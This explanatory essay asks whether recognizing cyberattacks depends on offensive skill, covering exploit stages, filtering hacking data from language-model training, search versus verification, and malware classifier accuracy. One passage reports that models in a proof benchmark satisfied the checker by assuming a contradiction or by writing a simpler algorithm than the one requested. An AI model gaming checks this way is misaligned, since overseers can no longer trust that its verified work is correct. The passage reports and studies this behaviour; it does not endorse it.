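# Whether recognizing a cyberattack requires the ability to carry it out

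## What recognizing an attack and carrying one out involve

A cyberattack is an attempt to make a computer system do something its owner does not permit, such as releasing private files or running an intruder's program. Defenders try to prevent attacks, notice the ones they fail to prevent, and work out afterwards what happened. Much of this work is recognition, which means detecting, classifying or explaining an attack, malicious code or a flaw. Production means making an attack that works. Many people think recognition takes less skill than production, while others think nobody recognizes attacks well without having learned to carry them out.

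The disagreement used to be mostly about training security staff. It now also concerns language models, because the companies that build them choose their training text. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. A model that never learned from exploit code should be less useful to attackers. It might still be able to spot an intrusion, judge a suspicious program or explain an attack, depending on what recognition requires.

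### Vulnerabilities, exploits and malware

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do something it should not. Official definitions are broader. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also includes weaknesses in an organization's procedures and internal controls. *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of flaws, also includes bad configuration and unexpected interactions between systems.

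An exploit is input or code that uses a vulnerability to gain an unauthorized effect. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that someone can trigger the vulnerability, and it often only crashes the program. People use the term "exploit" loosely. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* applies it to any software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, even if only to show that the vulnerability exists. A claim that a person or a model "can write exploits" may therefore refer to anything from crashing a program to taking over a machine.

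Malware, the software adversaries use to compromise a system, does not always involve exploits. CERT/CC defines an incident as a violation or attempted violation of a security policy, which may involve malware, exploits, vulnerabilities or none of these. For example, someone who logs in with a stolen password and copies a customer list has carried out an attack without exploiting a software flaw. To notice this attack, a defender needs to know how the account's owner normally behaves, and perhaps what thieves tend to do with stolen passwords, but skill at writing exploits would add little.

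Many defensive products detect attacks by matching signatures, which are stored patterns that identify known attacks. A signature might be a sequence of bytes that occurs in one malicious program and in no ordinary one. Someone has to obtain a sample of the attack and choose the pattern, after which software can do the matching automatically.

### From a bug to a reliable attack

Many serious vulnerabilities are memory-safety failures, in which a program reads or writes memory outside the area it reserved for the data. For example, a photo viewer might read the data size listed at the start of an image file, reserve that much memory, and then copy in all the data the file actually contains. If the file contains more data than the listed size, the copy runs past the end of the reserved area and overwrites whatever the program had stored next to it. A programmer who knows to check lengths can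 see this bug by reading the code and fix it by adding one comparison.

An attacker has to complete more steps. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides an attack on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, into 16 ordered capabilities in five tiers. Roughly the same stages apply to the photo viewer.

The attacker first needs an input that makes the program run the faulty lines. The input must also trigger the bug. In the photo viewer, an oversized file replaces neighboring data with nonsense, the program tries to use the nonsense, and the operating system shuts it down. That file is a proof of concept. Lee and Brumley note, however, that flaws in the part of V8 that compiles code while a program runs seldom cause a crash, because the damage consists of wrongly generated instructions.

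A crash interrupts the program but gives the attacker no control over it. To gain control, the attacker has to turn the bug into an exploit primitive, a partial power such as writing to a chosen memory address. In the photo viewer, the attacker would have to get something the program relies on placed just past the reserved area, so that the excess data changes it in a useful way. Protective measures make this harder. Operating systems load programs at random addresses, so an attacker who can write anywhere still has to find out where anything is. V8 also confines its own data to a region of memory called a sandbox, so Lee and Brumley rank primitives that work only inside the sandbox below those that reach the memory of the whole process.

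An attacker with strong enough primitives can make the program execute other instructions instead of its own. The highest level of control is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any code they choose on the target.

Even then the exploit may work only some of the time. Project Zero (2015), Google's team for finding unknown flaws, explained that the arrangement of memory varies between installations of the same Linux system, so an exploit can succeed from some starting arrangements and fail from others. The team added that certain classes of bug allow very reliable exploits. *Playing for K(H)eaps* traces many failures of Linux kernel exploits to the interaction between the memory allocator and the task scheduler, which makes the memory layout differ from the one the attacker expected. The same unpredictability makes it hard for defenders to reproduce a reported flaw.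 Lee and Brumley give credit for a primitive only if it works in three rounds, each with a different arrangement of memory.

"Each step demands different reasoning and different technical skill," they write. Security researchers likewise distinguish vulnerability discovery, finding a flaw that nobody pointed out in advance, from exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working exploit. The AI company Anthropic tests the two separately. After its model found bugs in the Firefox browser, Anthropic evaluated whether the model could also build tools to exploit them. For a large set of open-source programs, Anthropic grades the worst crash its models can cause on five levels, from a basic crash to complete control of the program's execution. Because the ability to attack is a matter of degree, and someone might crash the photo viewer but get no further, anyone who holds that recognition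 requires this ability has to state which stage they mean.

### The tasks of recognition

Defenders face tasks that differ at least as much as the stages of an attack do.

Spotting an intrusion usually means reading logs, the records that computers keep of logins, running programs and network connections. Companies collect these in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which raises alerts according to rules. Lindh (2014), a practitioner writing in the trade journal Virus Bulletin, describes a newcomer who opens such a system for the first time and finds 12,000 "security events". Many such alerts will be false positives, harmless items that the rules flag as malicious. The analyst sees only traces of what somebody did, such as the failed login, unusual process and minor configuration change listed in OffSec's *Blue Team vs Red Team* (2025), each of which might be harmless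 by itself.

Classifying a file is a narrower task. The analyst, or more often a program, has the whole file and must decide whether it is malicious and perhaps which family of malware it belongs to. Either can compare the file with large collections of labeled samples. The main difficulty is evasion, in which the attacker changes an attack so that it still works but a detector misses it.

A source code reviewer may be looking for accidental flaws, like the missing check in the photo viewer, or for something a malicious contributor planted. The review can happen before any attack. A false positive in code review is a reported flaw that is not real, and it wastes programmers' time.

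The last task is explaining an incident, which means reconstructing how the intruder got in, what they accessed and whether they left themselves a way back. Explaining an incident requires knowledge of how attacks work. The other tasks might not, since a program can match a signature without any account of how the malware works.

### How a language model learns about attacks

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights. During pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next in passages from an enormous collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the real continuation more probable. The weights come to encode much of the text's content. Text from the internet includes security advisories, exploit code and write-ups of real intrusions, so the model learns from these too. Developers then commonly train the model to refuse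 dangerous requests. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, objects that this leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, and that anyone who can download the weights can undo the refusals with further training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also cites work showing that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

This is why researchers are interested in data filtering, which means removing chosen material from the text and tasks used to train a model. In the project that O'Brien describes, which dealt with biological risks, the researchers used keyword lists and a machine-learning classifier to remove about 8–9% of the data, then trained models from scratch on the rest (University of Oxford, 2025). Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, filtered information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Material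 on cyberattacks looks harder to sort, since the same write-up of an intrusion may help both attackers and defenders. *DETER* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which the text left after filtering still teaches some of the unwanted capability, while removing more text also removes more of the wanted capabilities. For a model meant to help defenders, the wanted capabilities include recognizing attacks.

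### Ability, knowledge and exposure

The claim that recognition depends on offense could mean that the recognizer must be able to attack, must know how attacks work, or must have seen examples of them. A recognizer can meet one of these conditions without meeting all three. A historian of computer crime may know in detail how a famous intrusion worked and be unable to repeat it. A statistical program may have processed a million malware files without containing anything one would call knowledge of how they work. Each of the three claims also has a strong and a weak form.

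| Recognition depends on | Impossible without it | Worse without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Nobody, and no program, can recognize attacks without being able to carry them out | Defenders who can attack miss fewer attacks, or raise fewer false alarms, than comparable defenders who cannot |
| Knowledge | A recognizer with no account of how attacks work will fail | An account of how attacks work improves recognition, perhaps most for unfamiliar attacks |
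| Exposure | A recognizer that has never seen an attack cannot pick one out | Seeing examples improves recognition, perhaps only of attacks that resemble them |

One good counterexample disproves a claim of impossibility, at least for the task in question. The weaker claims are harder to settle because they require comparing recognizers that are otherwise alike, and the result can depend on the measure. For example, one defender might catch as many attacks as another but raise twice as many false alarms. The weaker claims also matter more to a developer, who will want to know how much a filter reduces the ability to recognize attacks.

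BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, makes a version of the weak exposure claim about misinformation rather than cyberattacks. It suggests that seeing examples of misinformation might help a model detect and critique it, and that developers may have to train versions of a model on different amounts of harmful content to find out which is safest.

### The practitioner's argument

The case for learning to attack is familiar in the security trade. Its steps are roughly these:

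1. The traces of an attack look, one at a time, like ordinary activity or ordinary code.
2. To pick out the traces that matter, a defender has to know what attackers do and how they get past security products.
3. Only people who have attacked, in earnest or in training, acquire that knowledge.
4. Therefore only people who have attacked know what to look for.

Lindh writes that many defenders are former network administrators who understand routing very well but not how exploits work. He asks how they could notice an intruder moving through a network without understanding what intruders do once inside. He recommends sending defenders to classes in exploit development or in penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission.

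Lindh's evidence is his professional experience, and it supports the second premise better than the third. The defenders he describes lack knowledge, and a class is one way to get it. He also recommends studying real attacks and trends (threat intelligence), which doesn't require carrying out attacks. OffSec extends the argument to writing detection rules, incident response and forensics, but claims only that offensive skill "enhances" defensive expertise, which is the weak form of the claim. The company sells training in attack techniques, and its article contains no measurements.

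Project Zero was founded partly on the same conviction, that "good defense requires a detailed knowledge of offense" (Hawkes, 2019, *Make 0day Hard*). The team also writes exploits, and Hawkes gives five reasons: to make sure people understand a bug's impact, identify other bugs that attackers could use in the same way, reveal new techniques, create urgency, and find where an exploit is fragile. These are good reasons for a team that wants software makers to fix bugs, but none of them concerns noticing an attack in progress.

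Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, which helps organizations handle vulnerability reports, makes a related argument about AI in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She argues that a developer cannot remove a model's ability to fix code and write scripts that test the fixes without making it worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. A script that tests a patch generally has to trigger the flaw, so her argument applies to the lower stages of the ladder, where the attacker has a proof of concept, but not obviously to the upper ones.

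### The filterer's argument

Those who would filter the training data reason as follows:

1. Defenders need to know about flaws: what kinds there are, how they look in code, and how to avoid or repair them.
2. Turning a flaw into a working exploit takes further knowledge, of exploitation techniques and of ways around protective measures, and defenders can do without it.
3. Developers can tell the two kinds of material apart and remove only the second.
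4. Therefore a model can learn to recognize attacks without learning to produce them.

Shay Ben-Moshe, a mathematician with a background in cybersecurity research, made an early proposal to leave cybersecurity knowledge out of the training data for developers' most advanced models, in a post on the forum LessWrong around 2023. He wanted to exclude all publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, general information about classes of vulnerability, protective measures and the techniques for defeating them, and cybersecurity tools, including antivirus capabilities. He was less sure about excluding the technical details of real incidents. He thought a small classifier could find such material and would not need to catch all of it, because models of the time learned little from a few documents. He also thought that most legitimate users would not miss the excluded knowledge and that specialists could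 train their own narrow models.

A commenter objected that a model without cybersecurity information would write insecure code. People would put that code on the internet without competent review, and criminals would take over the machines running it. At best the model would warn users that it lacked this information, but the commenter doubted that users in a hurry would listen.

Ben-Moshe replied that writing safe code "requires quite different knowledge from offensive cybersecurity". He agreed that information about common vulnerabilities, which are often ordinary bugs, should probably stay, at least for models that complete code, because programmers should know about them. He said that compilers and operating systems apply the protective measures automatically, so a model does not need to know about them, and that exploitation techniques are irrelevant to developers. He added that details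 of recent vulnerabilities help attackers target unpatched machines but do little for anyone writing new code.

The reply contains the filterer's first two premises and drops part of the original list, which had included whole classes of vulnerability. Both sides were discussing how to write secure code, which is a narrower question than the one about recognition. An analyst who reads logs or explains how an intruder got in may well need the incident reports and the knowledge of attackers' tools that the proposal would remove or put in doubt. Another commenter worried that attention to filtering would distract from the risk of an AI clever enough to work out hacking from scratch. Ben-Moshe sympathized, and pointed out that he had disclaimed any large effect on risks from superintelligence in his post.

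### Which evidence tests which premise

Several kinds of evidence bear on the practitioner's argument. Malware classifiers sort files but cannot write them, so they test the claim that recognition is impossible without the ability to attack. Anomaly detectors flag departures from a learned picture of normal behavior. They may never have encountered an attack, so they test whether recognition requires exposure to attacks. Changes in attackers' methods bear on the second premise. If detectors fail whenever methods change, the people who maintain them need to know how attackers adapt. Studies that compare defenders with and without experience of attacking address the third premise, that only attacking teaches what to look for.

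Two cases are difficult for the filterer's first premise, that knowing about flaws is enough. The first is malicious code written to look innocent, which may contain no recognizable flaw. The second is the practice of demanding a working exploit before believing a bug report. If reviewers cannot tell real flaws from imagined ones without an exploit, judging code depends partly on producing exploits.

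The second premise implies that it is possible to be good at finding flaws without being good at exploiting them, which evaluations can test by scoring the same language models on both skills. A correlation between the two scores would not show that the skills are inseparable, because a generally stronger model is likely to do better at everything. Evidence on how detailed an explanation must be to help an attacker is relevant to the third premise, that developers can sort the material.

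To test the conclusion itself, researchers would train two models that differ only in that one's training data lacks the filtered material, then give both the same recognition tasks. This directly varies exposure, but it tests the role of knowledge and ability only to the extent that the filtered model failed to acquire them from the remaining text. Researchers therefore also have to measure how well each model can produce attacks.

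## Whether checking is easier than producing

The filterer's argument is appealing partly because people can often check an answer they could not have found themselves. If attacking is like finding an answer, and recognizing an attack is like checking one, recognition should take less skill. Computer scientists study this difference as search versus verification. It helps defenders with some tasks but not others.

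### Search and verification

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. A simple method is to divide by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, but the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Checking the answer takes a single multiplication, 83 × 97.

The difference in difficulty between factoring a number and checking its factors grows with the size of the number, and RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on it. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported that an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor a 270-digit number. This took coordinated computing capacity but no new algorithm, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). Anyone with a laptop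 can check the result in a fraction of a second by multiplying the two factors.

Sometimes a search has a shortcut. The number 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100, so it equals 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Somebody who notices this has both factors without dividing anything. The difficulty of a search therefore depends on the best method found so far, and someone may find a better one. Aaronson (2026) describes a recent case in *Now It Can Be Told*. Some newer encryption standards rely on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that experts had thought were hard even for quantum computers. An AI at Anthropic then found a far faster quantum algorithm for these problems, though it is still too slow to use.

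The general question can be stated precisely as whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved that NP contains any others.

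In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a computer has to look up 44,850 pairs. Without the list, nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ but does not expect to see a proof. He adds that whether they differ might matter little in practice, because P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing programs solve the cases people care about.

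The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, failed in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must set n variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, and each clause offers three ways to satisfy it. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). P versus NP remains open. The refutations have had no practical effect so far. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every setting on any puzzle small enough to fit in a computer's memory. But the hypothesis can no longer be used to support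 the claim that checking is easier than producing. That claim rests on the belief that P and NP differ, and on long experience of problems like factoring.

### A crashing file and a program without one

Suppose a stranger sends the makers of a photo viewer an image file and says it crashes the program. If the viewer crashes when they open the file, they have confirmed the claim. They don't need to know how the stranger found the file or how an attacker could use the crash to take control of the machine.

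Suppose instead that the stranger sends only the viewer's code and asks whether any file would crash it. There are $256^{100}$ possible 100-byte files, a number with 241 digits, so nobody can try them all. Fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of varied inputs, find many crashes, but a fuzzer that finds none has still tried only a tiny fraction of the possible files. A reviewer who reads the code and spots the missing length check has found a shortcut, like the person who noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7².

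An attacker who starts from the code alone faces the same search as the reviewer. The attacker may have the easier job, because one flaw is enough, whereas a reviewer who wants to call the viewer safe has to show that no file can crash it. The attacker must later search for exploit primitives and ways around protective measures. The reviewer can skip those searches, but still has to look for flaws without an answer to check.

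A mathematical proof can establish that no crashing input exists, and a computer can check it line by line, but someone has to find the proof first. Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification, the practice of writing such proofs, has been too expensive for almost everyone. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, the researchers automatically turned existing fuzzing tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program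 of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. AI has made finding proofs much cheaper, but it still takes far more work than opening one file.

Even when a tester has the input that triggers a bug, running it confirms the bug only if the failure is visible. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures, such as crashes, that automated tools detect. If a photo-sharing site shows a private album to a stranger, the page loads normally, and a tester has to know that the album was private to see anything wrong. Somebody skilled at memory corruption may well lack that knowledge of the site's rules.

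### Cohen's argument against a perfect detector

A detector that could read any program and decide whether it was malicious would make the search unnecessary. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no such detector can exist for viruses, which he defined as programs that infect other programs. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone has written a detector, D, which reads any program, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether that program is a virus.
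2. Anyone who has D can write a program, C, that contains a copy of D and begins by running it on C's own code.
3. C then does the opposite of whatever D predicts. If D's answer is "virus", C infects nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", C infects another program.
4. D's answer about C is therefore wrong in both cases, which contradicts the first step.

Adding a special rule for C to D creates a new detector, and the same method produces a new program that defeats it.

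Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives a second proof that doesn't rely on a contrived program like C, which contains its own detector. It starts with any program P and adds an instruction to infect a file once P has finished. The combined program is a virus exactly when P eventually stops, because otherwise it never reaches that instruction. (P might itself infect files, so Evans first redirects everything it writes to a temporary copy.) A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for all programs. The same difficulty affects almost any question about what a program will do, a result called Rice's theorem. The photo viewer's reviewer faces it too, because no method can decide, for every program, whether some input makes it crash.

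These proofs do not rule out detecting a given virus, and Cohen himself wrote that "any particular virus can be detected by a particular detection scheme". His example is a virus that marks infected files with a fixed number in the first line, which a defender can look for. If the attacker changes the number, the defender can look for the new one. The proofs also allow a detector that is right nearly all the time. Evans points out that a detector can avoid missing any virus by flagging every program, or avoid all false alarms by flagging none, and that makers of antivirus software look for a tolerable mix of the two errors.

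Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle one could run a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. This is little help in practice, because a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory has $2^{131072}$ possible states, a number more than 39,000 digits long.

Cohen and Evans disagree about whether a detector could be perfect if it watched a program's behavior instead of reading its code. Cohen thought that precise detection by behavior was also impossible. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, so a monitor would need to tell the compiler's legitimate uses from its harmful ones. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a behavioral detector could not be perfect, because it can block an action as it happens and doesn't have to predict it. He concedes that someone must first define malicious behavior precisely without forbidding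 useful programs. Both positions leave the defender with the same problem of deciding what counts as legitimate.

The undecidability proofs do not support the practitioner's view either. They apply to every detection program, whatever its author knows, so even a detector written by an expert attacker fails on its own version of C.

### Whether language models judge better than they produce

The theory is about how many steps an algorithm needs. A language model's skills depend instead on what it has learned, and it may have learned to produce something without learning to judge it.

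In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI separated the abilities to generate an answer, discriminate between flawed and sound answers, and write a critique that points out the flaw. They expected recognizing errors to be easier than avoiding them, and compared this to NP. The models' main task was to summarize what a passage contained on a given topic. The researchers trained each model on summarizing and criticizing together, so that anything it knew when writing would also be available when judging.

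Human reviewers found a deliberately misleading flaw in a summary 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize their own work improved even faster. However, the researchers found no clear sign that critique was catching up with discrimination. They concluded that the larger models had relevant knowledge without putting it into words. A security model with the same weakness might correctly flag a script as malicious but give the analyst no usable reason.

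One of the team's artificial tasks was 3-SAT, in which the model had to either find a setting of the variables that satisfies every clause or name a clause that a proposed setting failed to satisfy. Naming the clause only requires checking the clauses one by one. Even on tasks chosen so that critiques were easy to evaluate, the improvement with scale was less consistent than for summaries.

A year later, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) argued that models could reverse the order usual in people, for whom producing something is harder than understanding it. A person who can write a good essay can normally answer questions about it. The paper compared how well models generated text and images with how well they chose among candidate answers or answered questions about their own output. Results varied by task but supported the hypothesis that a model can generate well without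 understanding equally well. If this held for attacks, a model might write a plausible piece of malware and fail to recognize a similar one. That would invalidate the inference from "can produce" to "can recognize", on which the practitioner partly relies, and undercut the filterer's hope that recognition is easy.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since their models were far weaker than those of 2026. Researchers now call the difference between producing and checking the generation-verification gap, and they routinely exploit it by having a model produce many candidate solutions to a mathematics or programming problem and using a verifier to choose among them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews this work and finds that the gap does not appear everywhere. One earlier study found no gap on a set of trivia questions, but *The Future of Facts* attributes this to how well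 covered the facts were, not to the absence of any gap for factual questions. It treats the reversal that West and colleagues reported as belonging to a different class of task. It also cites a proposal that repeated self-improvement makes generation and verification converge. On this account, a developer cannot rely on a single gap to infer how well a model with a given skill at attacking recognizes attacks.

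*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) argues that models write code well because the model proposes programs by statistical search and a separate tool checks them by fixed rules. Fields without an independent checker cannot divide the work this way. An exploit developer has such a checker, because running the exploit on a test machine shows whether it gains control. An analyst who suspects an intrusion often has no comparable test.

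Outside checkers also have limits. *AlgoVeri* (2026) asked models including GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini-3 Flash to write classical algorithms with proofs that they were correct, and allowed 15 rounds of repairs. Some models satisfied the proof checker by assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, or by implementing a simpler algorithm than the one requested. *VeriContest* (2026) found that once models could write programs the checker was able to read, they still struggled with the reasoning in the proofs. By October, Claude's 180 million lines of proofs had shown that this was much less of an obstacle, at least for memory errors. But a more capable model may also be better at finding loopholes in a check. A defender who relies on an automatic check has to make sure that it tests the property they care about.

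### Which recognition tasks resemble checking

The tasks of recognition differ in what the defender has at the start.

| Task | What the defender starts with | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a reported crash | The program and the input | Checking |
| Matching a file to a signature | The file and the stored pattern | Checking |
| Judging an unfamiliar file | The file alone | Neither, strictly |
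| Reviewing code for unknown flaws | The code alone | Search |
| Spotting an intrusion in logs | Many events, most of them harmless | Search, then checking |
| Explaining an incident | The damage and the surviving records | Search, then checking |

Judging whether an unfamiliar file is malicious is hard to class as either checking or producing. The analyst has the whole program but has not been given evidence that would settle the question, and by Cohen's argument, no method always works. In practice, a classifier judges the file by its resemblance to earlier files, which is neither a search through everything the program might do nor a check of a finished answer.

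Searching logs is much easier than searching for a crashing input. The newcomer in Lindh's account had 12,000 security events to look through, all of which had already happened, whereas the number of possible files has 241 digits. The hard part is choosing which login to ask about. After that, a phone call to the account's owner may settle whether it was suspicious for good reason. Explaining an incident is similar, except that the analyst proposes a whole sequence of events and tests it against records that the intruder may have deleted or altered.

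Experience carrying out attacks could plausibly help with the search tasks by suggesting where to look. It helps little when the defender already has the crashing file or the matching signature. For code review, the relevant experience is in finding vulnerabilities, which attackers and reviewers both do.

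## Malware classifiers that detect without being able to attack

A malware classifier takes a file as input and outputs a number. It can't write a virus or break into a machine, so it is a test case for whether recognizing an attack requires the ability to carry one out.

Researchers have built classifiers of this kind since at least 2001. Most use static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the file on an isolated machine (a sandbox) and records what it does. Static analysis is quicker, and it can classify a file before the file can do harm.

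### From a file to a verdict

A static classifier usually works from features, which are measurements that other software takes from the file. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides features for 1.1 million Windows programs so that researchers can compare their classifiers on the same data. It represents each file as a list of 2,351 numbers, including the file's size, the Windows functions it calls, how often each byte value occurs, counts of text strings such as web addresses, and entropy. Entropy measures how random the bytes look, from 0 to 8 bits per byte, and is close to 8 for compressed or encrypted data.

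The classifier also needs labeled examples. Anderson and Roth took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. They counted a file as malicious if more than 40 products flagged it and as benign if none did. Their training data contained 300,000 files of each kind, plus 300,000 unlabeled ones that the classifier did not use.

The training procedure builds decision trees from the labeled files. A tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to a file's features and produces a number that is added to the file's total. Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors, a method called gradient boosting. Anderson and Roth's classifier had 100 trees.

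Suppose such a classifier receives a program called invoice.exe. Every figure in this example is invented except the number of trees and the threshold.

1. The software measures the file. Its main section has an entropy of 7.8, it calls on only four Windows functions, and it has no digital signature from a publisher.
2. The first tree asks whether the entropy is above 7.2 and then whether the file has a signature. The answers lead to +1.1.
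3. The second tree asks whether the file calls on fewer than ten functions, and adds 0.8.
4. The third tree finds an ordinary icon and subtracts 0.3. The other 97 trees together add 0.9, for a total of 2.5.
5. A standard formula, $1/(1+e^{-2.5})$, turns the total into a score of 0.92.
6. The score is above the threshold of 0.871, so the classifier flags the file.

If the same file had been signed, the first tree might have added only 0.2 to its score. The total would then have been 0.83, and the classifier would have let the file through. No part of the calculation represents what invoice.exe would do to a computer.

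The threshold sets the balance between missed malware and false alarms. Anderson and Roth's value of 0.871 kept false positives below 0.1% of the benign test files.

A neural network can do without the hand-designed features. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, which takes the raw bytes of a program, up to about two million of them. It applies 128 learned filters to successive stretches of 500 bytes and keeps only each filter's strongest response, wherever it occurs in the file. The last layers combine these responses into a score. Keeping the strongest response matters because an attacker may insert a little malicious code into a large and otherwise ordinary program.

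### Detection rates on EMBER and EMBER2024

Anderson and Roth tested their classifier on 200,000 files that appeared after the training files. It detected about 93% of the malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 98.2% at a rate of 1%. They also trained MalConv on the underlying programs, and it detected slightly less at the same two rates, 92.2% and 97.3%. Their tree-based classifier took three hours to train on a laptop, while MalConv took ten days on two graphics processors. Raff and colleagues had trained the original MalConv on 400,000 files and then on about two million. The larger collection raised its accuracy from 88.1% to 94.0% on one test set and from 89.6% to 90.9% on another.

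These results are dated, partly because files that more than 40 antivirus products flag are, as Anderson and Roth acknowledged, relatively easy to detect. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the current benchmark, which covers 3,238,315 files from September 2023 to December 2024, including Windows programs, Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. A file is labeled malicious if at least five antivirus products without known ties to one another flag it. Joyce and colleagues trained a boosted-tree classifier on about 2.6 million files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on the 606,000 files from the next 12. It detected 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. This is lower than the 2018 figure, but it doesn't show that classifiers have become worse, because the files are more varied and include less obvious malware.

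EMBER2024 also has a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal flagged at first. At least 30 days later, enough products flagged them for the dataset to label them malicious. Joyce and colleagues mixed these files with the 303,000 benign test files and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of flagged files that are malicious, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the malware. A perfect classifier would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.02. The classifier scored 0.57, which is far better than chance, but it did not separate many of the challenge files cleanly from benign ones.

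### How detectors decay

Many published results for malware classifiers are inflated because of how researchers chose the test files. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed this with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016 and identified two kinds of bias.

Temporal bias arises when researchers shuffle files from different years before splitting them into training and test sets. The classifier can then train on a 2016 variant of some malware and be tested on its 2015 relative, which could never happen in use. Avoiding this bias requires reliable dates. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) reports that the date stored in a Windows program is often wrong, in benign programs as well as malicious ones. Researchers therefore often use the date when VirusTotal first received the file.

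Spatial bias comes from testing on too high a proportion of malware. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 80 malicious and 45 benign apps, so 64% of its alarms are correct. If 900 are malicious, it flags 720 malicious and 5 benign apps, so 99% of its alarms are correct. Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10% malware as realistic for Android, but one of the classifiers they examined got its published score of up to 0.99 from a test with 86% malware.

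That score is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags). When 10% of the apps were malware but training and testing both used a mix of apps from different dates, the two main classifiers in the study scored 0.91 and 0.83. When the researchers trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

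Later work covers longer periods. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to five years of Android apps. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from as late as 2025. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) followed a static Windows malware classifier for a year after training. The table gives the best-known or strongest static classifier from each study.

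| Study | Files | F1 in the easier test | F1 on later files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | 129,728 Android apps | 0.91, dates shuffled | 0.58, average over two years |
| Kan and colleagues | 259,230 Android apps | 0.85, dates shuffled | 0.50, average over four years |
| Kamol and colleagues | 858,859 Android apps | 0.92, the year after training | 0.36, average for 2018–2025 |
| Saul and colleagues | 90,893 Windows programs | 0.975, soon after training | 0.91, after one year |

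Windows classifiers seem to stay effective longer. Kan and colleagues also trained one on three months of EMBER data, and it averaged 0.80 over the next 21 months, even though EMBER's creators had deliberately included malware that was harder to classify in the 2018 files. They suggest that Windows malware changes more steadily because Windows does.

Changes in attackers' methods explain only part of the decay. Kamol and colleagues found that the features of harmless Android apps drifted further from their 2013 values than those of malware did, probably because programmers had moved to new tools and functions. A classifier that learned what harmless apps looked like in 2013 would go out of date even if attackers never changed their methods.

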